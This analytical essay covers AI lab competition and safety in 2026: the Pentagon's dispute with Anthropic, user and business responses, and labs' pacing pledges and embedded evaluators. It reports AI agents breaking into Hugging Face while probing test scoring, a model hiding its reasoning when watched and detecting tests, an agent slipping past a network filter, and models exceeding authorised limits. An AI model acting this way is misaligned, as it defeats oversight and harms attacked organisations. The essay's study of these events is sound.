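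The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its restrictions and then accepted a contract with OpenAI that included restrictions on the same subjects. OpenAI had asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and told it that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

### What the courts have decided

Two courts have reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The judge called the company's supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

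The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision two to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But the majority held that the 2018 law has no such requirement. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question under that law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

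The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. The majority thought these examples made the fear reasonable.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but doesn't ban it from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.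 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

If the ruling stands, it could affect other developers too. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's military contract lets it keep control of its filters. The Pentagon could make a similar complaint about OpenAI if the two had a dispute.

### Downloads, daily use and money

Consumers reacted very differently. Claude reached first place on Apple's US download chart on Saturday 28 February, according to *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026). *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app that Saturday as on the day before.

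The dispute can't explain all of Claude's rise. The app climbed from 124th on Apple's chart on 28 January to roughly the top 20 or 30 by 22 February, two days before Hegseth met Amodei.

Daily use changed much less than downloads. Claude's US daily users rose by 12% on the Friday, 5% on the Saturday and 8% on the Sunday. ChatGPT's fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but some of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since its daily users were only 2% below the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so a 12% rise for Claude equaled only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's users.

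Some of the new users paid. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, or 60% over the two days. A paid subscription is better evidence of commitment than a free download, though some users may have subscribed for only a month.

### Did the new users stay?

Later figures suggest that many did. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* collected data from the analytics firms Apptopia and Similarweb. Claude's monthly US downloads rose from nearly 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September. But its share of daily AI app users was far higher in September than in January.

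| Measure | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily AI app users, January 2026 | 1.4% | 41.8% |
| Share of daily AI app users, September 2026 | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Minutes a day per daily user, September 2026 | 27 | 23.1 |
| Share of visits to the top AI assistants' websites, August 2026 | 9.6% | 57% |

People who join a website during a rush of publicity often leave soon afterwards. But 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25%, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). The figure was published in September, so it may include some people who joined during the dispute.

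ChatGPT lost market share without shrinking. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that its app had passed a billion monthly users by June. Between January and March, Claude's monthly downloads rose by 6.75 million, while the total for all AI apps rose by 6.46 million. Claude's rivals lost only about 290,000 monthly downloads combined, so most of Claude's surge came from extra demand, not from people choosing it over another app that month.

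OpenAI also kept its lead in consumer revenue. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that ChatGPT had about three times as many paying US consumers as Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026). In July and August, Claude added subscribers more slowly and lost more of them, while ChatGPT recovered after launching several new products. Over a few months, product quality seems to matter more to most users than the spring dispute.

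The dispute could still have a lasting effect by getting people to try Claude. More than 80% of users actively use only one chatbot, according to Apptopia, and most of them may never compare it with another unless something prompts them to. But Anthropic needed a good product to keep those new users, and a stricter developer with a worse model could not have kept them.

It is also unclear how far these users were rewarding safety. They were reacting to surveillance and weapons, which are easy to understand and had been widely covered in the news. Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped the old commitment to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei. That change bears much more directly on the risk of a catastrophe than the Pentagon dispute does. Four days later, Claude was the most downloaded app in the country. The Pentagon story may have drawn attention away from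 the policy change, but Digiday wrote that the public seemed to be responding to the dispute it could see and not to the details of the policy.

### Demand for fewer limits

Other users want a chatbot that will do more. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok animated companions, including one called Ani that would hold sexual conversations. When people used Grok to undress real women in photographs a few months later, xAI first responded by charging them for the feature, so it evidently expected some of them to pay.

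Character.AI built a larger business on companionship. Its founders left Google in 2021 after Google declined to release their chatbot, partly on safety grounds, so the company is an early example of a developer that broke away to follow looser rules. Customers rewarded the looser product, and millions of people, many of them teenagers, used it to talk to invented characters. Families then sued the company over suicides and self-harm by young users. In November 2025, under pressure from the lawsuits and public anger, it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with the characters.

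OpenAI has gone back and forth on sexual content in ChatGPT. In August 2025 Altman cited not adding a "sex bot avatar" as an example of a decision that was good for the world but not for growth. Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. OpenAI postponed the launch, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. Demand was strong enough to change OpenAI's policy in two months, but not to get the product released. A failure of the age checks would have exposed children to sexual content, which parents and regulators would have noticed immediately.

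Users also complain when a safeguard makes a chatbot less pleasant. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering people, with the less warm GPT-5. So many users protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most users had apparently accepted the change, but a small, vocal group of paying customers had delayed it by six months.

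Permissiveness doesn't seem to have given Grok a decisive advantage. Its daily users spent 23.4 minutes a day on it in September, about the same as ChatGPT's users and less than Claude's. Many people want sexual content or a flattering companion, but many more want help with their work and don't care whether a chatbot will flirt.

### Business customers

Businesses provide a large part of Anthropic's income. About 45% of its revenue comes from its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, according to Rijo. This side of the business kept growing despite the Pentagon's blacklisting. Corporate log-ins to Claude, which Similarweb uses as a rough measure of business use, have roughly quadrupled since March.

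These companies may have admired Anthropic's stand, but they would have done the same if they had only wanted a good programming assistant. Both figures fit either explanation, and the second is simpler.

A business can check some kinds of safety for itself, such as whether a model invents facts, goes offline or deletes files it was told to leave alone. It can also demand a contract that stops the developer from training on its data, and sue if the developer breaks it. A bank that leaks its customers' records will suffer for it, so it has good reason to pay more for a developer it trusts with them. Developers already compete on these things, and would do so even if none of them broke from a leading lab's safety rules.

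But businesses have much less reason to ask how well a developer protects its models from theft, and no good way to check the answer. A company that learns of a weakness may still accept it. Microsoft tested Grok 4, found it less aligned than comparable models, and offered it to its cloud customers with a warning.

Businesses can see a strict safeguard as a fault, for example when a filter on biological weapons blocks a vaccine company's ordinary questions. The Pentagon made a more serious version of this complaint when it argued that a model that might refuse an order was unreliable. Making a model more reliable usually helps a developer improve both safety and profit, but by "reliable" the Pentagon meant that the model would carry out any lawful instruction.

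A customer as large as the Pentagon can also affect companies that have no dispute with Anthropic. Steptoe says the Pentagon has told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems, and expects it to press harder after the ruling. This is the opposite of California's effect on car exhaust standards, because here the large buyer is insisting on the looser rule. But the effect may not spread as far, because a developer can easily give one customer different terms, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

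Refusing customers can cost a developer a lot of money even when they do not retaliate. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is the company's own estimate, but other customers seem unlikely to have made up for the loss by paying more.

### Which safeguards can pay for themselves?

Customers can reward a safety practice if they can see it and if they, or someone they care about, would suffer without it. Many of the practices that matter most for preventing a catastrophe fail to meet one or both conditions. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the cases above.

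| Practice | What can a customer see? | Who suffers if it is missing? | Likely response of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping customers' data private | Contract terms, audits, past leaks | Mostly the customer | Reward it |
| Making AI agents stick to their instructions | Mistakes in everyday work | The customer, and sometimes others | Reward it |
| Refusing surveillance or weapons work | A public dispute, if there is one | Mostly people who aren't customers | Some consumers reward it, and the customer who wanted the work punishes it |
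| Filtering questions about pathogens | Mainly the harmless questions it blocks | Anyone | Punish it mildly |
| Protecting models from theft | Almost nothing | Anyone | Ignore it |
| Delaying a dangerous model | A competitor's better model | Anyone | Punish it |

The second row is more encouraging than it looks. As companies give AI agents more unsupervised work, they have more to lose from an agent that ignores its limits, and some of the research that prevents this may also help control much more powerful systems. The overlap is incomplete, because an agent could behave well in every task a customer gives it and still be dangerous in a situation that no customer has tested.

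A developer could try to make its hidden safeguards visible by paying for independent audits and advertising the results, as forestry companies do with labels on timber. But shoppers who bought labelled timber already cared about forests. A label certifying protection against model theft would attract far fewer customers unless a large buyer required it. The Pentagon would be an obvious candidate, since a foreign spy who stole a model it uses could study how the American military's AI systems behave. It used its buying power in 2026 to get restrictions removed, but it could also use that power to demand better security from every developer that wants its business.

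## Did the leading developers match each other's restraint in 2026?

Customers tend to punish a developer for delaying a model, so a lab that wants to slow down has to hope its rivals will slow down too. In the second half of 2026, several labs had good reasons to be more careful at the same time, and some of their chief executives said so publicly. Those months are the most direct test so far of whether leading developers match each other's restraint.

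### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

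In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Astra's testers had told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe. It detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

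At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into organisations, three in all, during tests it had set up wrongly. It stopped its external hacking tests and, for several weeks, some of the riskier parts of its training. Both companies had therefore paused some work by the end of August, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own agents, so neither pause is evidence that one lab was following the other.

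### Amodei's plan

The case for slowing down together came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September, two months after a staff letter had asked for the means to do it. He gave two reasons for writing it then. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

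- Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some banks already have government supervisors working among their staff in this way.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
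- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did. It could not take the other two steps alone.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, and researchers would have had little to study. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

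The evaluators are a better response to the Hugging Face attack than they may appear. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the attack, which happened much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the model also can't check whether the company monitors all the copies it uses internally, or how it responds to a monitor's alarms.

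### Who agreed to what

Altman replied the same day that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. He also promised the same measure as Anthropic, giving independent evaluators employee-like access. This is probably the clearest case on record of one leading AI developer matching another, as OpenAI's first safety framework, published in 2023, didn't mention Anthropic's.

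Musk replied "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Observer's opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) defends a similar position by comparing AI to medicine, where laboratories can develop dangerous compounds as long as nobody sells them untested. The comparison fails for accidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, because holding back a product would not have prevented the attack.

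Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg did not express support. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. A company can be careful without joining a common effort, so his answer doesn't show that Meta was less cautious than xAI.

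Trump rejected a slowdown. But on 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignores it faces only bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

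Meta was able to join the Accord, although its chief executive had just argued against a joint slowdown, because the Accord commits its members to less than Amodei had asked for. It relies on visiting auditors, who are a weaker check than a team working in the building, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. As with the first safety frameworks, the less demanding commitment was adopted most widely.

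### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic took about a month to bring in its first team of independent evaluators, announcing on 15 October that METR had started work there (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. The largest differences are between METR's position at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

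| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records relevant to agreed questions |
| Known limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | Access only within the agreed scope |
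| Control over publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms at Anthropic and adds that both labs at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less favorable terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

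Apollo Research's task is to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells the team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

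The other three have narrower jobs. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than evaluation.

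Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but argues that OpenAI has not provided the employee-like access Altman promised, because it gives assessors access to only a few agreed subjects. He is right about the wording of the promise, since an employee who came across something alarming in another team's work could ask about it, while an assessor with a fixed scope may never see it. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise. Anthropic has come closer, though Mowshowitz thinks it has also fallen short of full employee-like access.

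Both companies also choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, as the garages in New York did with their customers. Publication rights reduce that risk, and so would a rule that someone else must choose the evaluators.

### The models that kept coming

Companies kept releasing models after endorsing a slower pace. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. xAI released Grok 4.7 the same month. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

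These launches are weak evidence of bad faith, because a model released in the autumn was probably well into development before the essay appeared, and Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing models. But they show why holding back puts a lab at a disadvantage. A lab that withheld a finished model for those two months would have done so while its rivals released several.

OpenAI did hold back late in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and there is little reason to doubt that.

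The behavior of OpenAI's own agents explains its pause better than Amodei's call does, although the timing might suggest a response to him. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

### Two announcements on 30 November

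Anthropic made its largest sacrifice at the end of the autumn, when Amodei (2026) announced the six-week training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Training would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. IANS reports in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that smaller research projects are continuing, and that the models Anthropic is holding back from general release had not met its standards.

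Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, and it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That number is both alarming and reassuring, though Amodei says it is typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry.

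Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait would cause a proportionally larger delay if labs were producing new models faster. If a lab takes 120 days to produce each new generation of models, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to the cycle, and a 90-day wait at most 75%. If AI shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same waits add at most 47% and 300%. The real delays would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

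Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors were not obviously worried. Anthropic's recently listed shares were up 8% around the time of the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Share prices move for many reasons, but this rise did not support the expectation that the market would punish caution.

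A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay. They proposed that the industry limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

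OpenAI wants to base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI has started to publish its own results, which rivals could find useful. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't check the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

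The essay doesn't specify a first limit, who would enforce it or what the penalty would be. Amodei's outline for a law is more specific. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could block a model's training, internal use or sale. Some politicians think even that is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

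### Copying a rival, or reacting to the same scare?

It is hard to tell whether the leading developers matched each other's restraint in 2026, because two labs that independently become more careful after the same accident can look as if they are in a race to the top. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July that models did things in testing that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Each company therefore had its own reasons to become more careful, whatever the others did.

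Altman's pledge on evaluators passes the test, because he adopted a particular measure that a rival had just proposed and said so. It is harder to tell why OpenAI followed through. When it announced its four assessors, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. At about the same time, California sued the company, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI might have let the evaluators in because of the promise, the Accord or the lawsuit. As with the safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, a rival's example and government pressure came too close together for anyone to fully separate their effects.

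Anthropic's delay is a clearer test of matching, since Amodei presented it as a precaution and not a response to an incident. If another lab postponed a training run without an accident of its own, that would be good evidence of matching, but it was too early to expect this by the start of December. The sequence also fits an explanation less flattering to Anthropic, in which OpenAI made a real sacrifice by stopping work in September and Anthropic followed two months later. Anthropic gives its own reasons for the delay, but any company in its position would do the same.

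OpenAI's essay on superintelligence was probably not a reply to Amodei's, although it came out the same day. Pachocki had presented the idea of perplexity thresholds on 22 November.

Amodei thinks outsiders underestimate how strongly labs influence one another. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates say this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so his account is hard to test.

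He also admits that a lab raises other labs' standards more when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that a lab can still raise standards to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race less, since a company that can set an example from second place doesn't need to build the world's most powerful model to do it.

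OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such ignorance makes restraint harder to sustain. Evaluators who work inside several labs could reduce it, and METR now works inside two. But at OpenAI, METR is examining only one training run and one set of monitors, so it could not assure Anthropic that OpenAI had slowed down overall.

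### Would a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

Leading companies have an obvious interest in rules that preserve their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears that companies with large legal departments will write the rules and then shut everyone else out.

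Rules with a fixed cost favor large companies. If testing, evaluators and lawyers cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Anthropic's version of a waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it delays the leader and gives the companies behind it time to catch up. A law that combined fixed costs with a waiting period could favor either the leader or the companies behind it, depending on where it set the threshold for the expensive duties.

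In reply to Karpf's worry, Amodei says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, which is why he wants legislation. That fairly answers the charge that he wants to set the pace himself, but not Le Pogam's other objection, that he says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could block it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that any policy should avoid putting careful labs at a disadvantage and avoid mechanisms that could concentrate power in a few companies. Voluntary restraint fails the first condition because it puts only the labs that practise it at a disadvantage.

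Competition law is another obstacle, because courts are normally suspicious of competitors who agree to delay products, whatever their motives. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. The legal risk is lowest when one company makes a decision and a rival independently does the same, as with the promises on evaluators, and highest when companies agree on a shared timetable, which would slow the industry much more. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would remove most of this risk, because the companies would not need to agree on one themselves.

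### The labs outside the agreement

Neither the Accord nor the exchange between Amodei and Altman binds a Chinese developer. China's government suspects the proposals are an attempt by American companies to hold China back. Amodei has given it some grounds for suspicion, because he wants tighter export controls on advanced chips alongside safety talks. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he argues that democracies need as large a lead as possible to have room to slow down, and he considers a worldwide pause unlikely. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

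Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has endangered the lead. But the extra time he called valuable in his first essay was a year or two, which would use up the whole lead. American labs could take that long without being overtaken only if China also slowed down or export controls held it back much further.

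Downloadable models make the problem worse for misuse, because the best of them are not far behind the leading models and nobody can make an anonymous user wait 14 days before running one. A slowdown by the leading developers would still help, because it would delay the most advanced abilities and, in turn, the distilled copies that other developers make.
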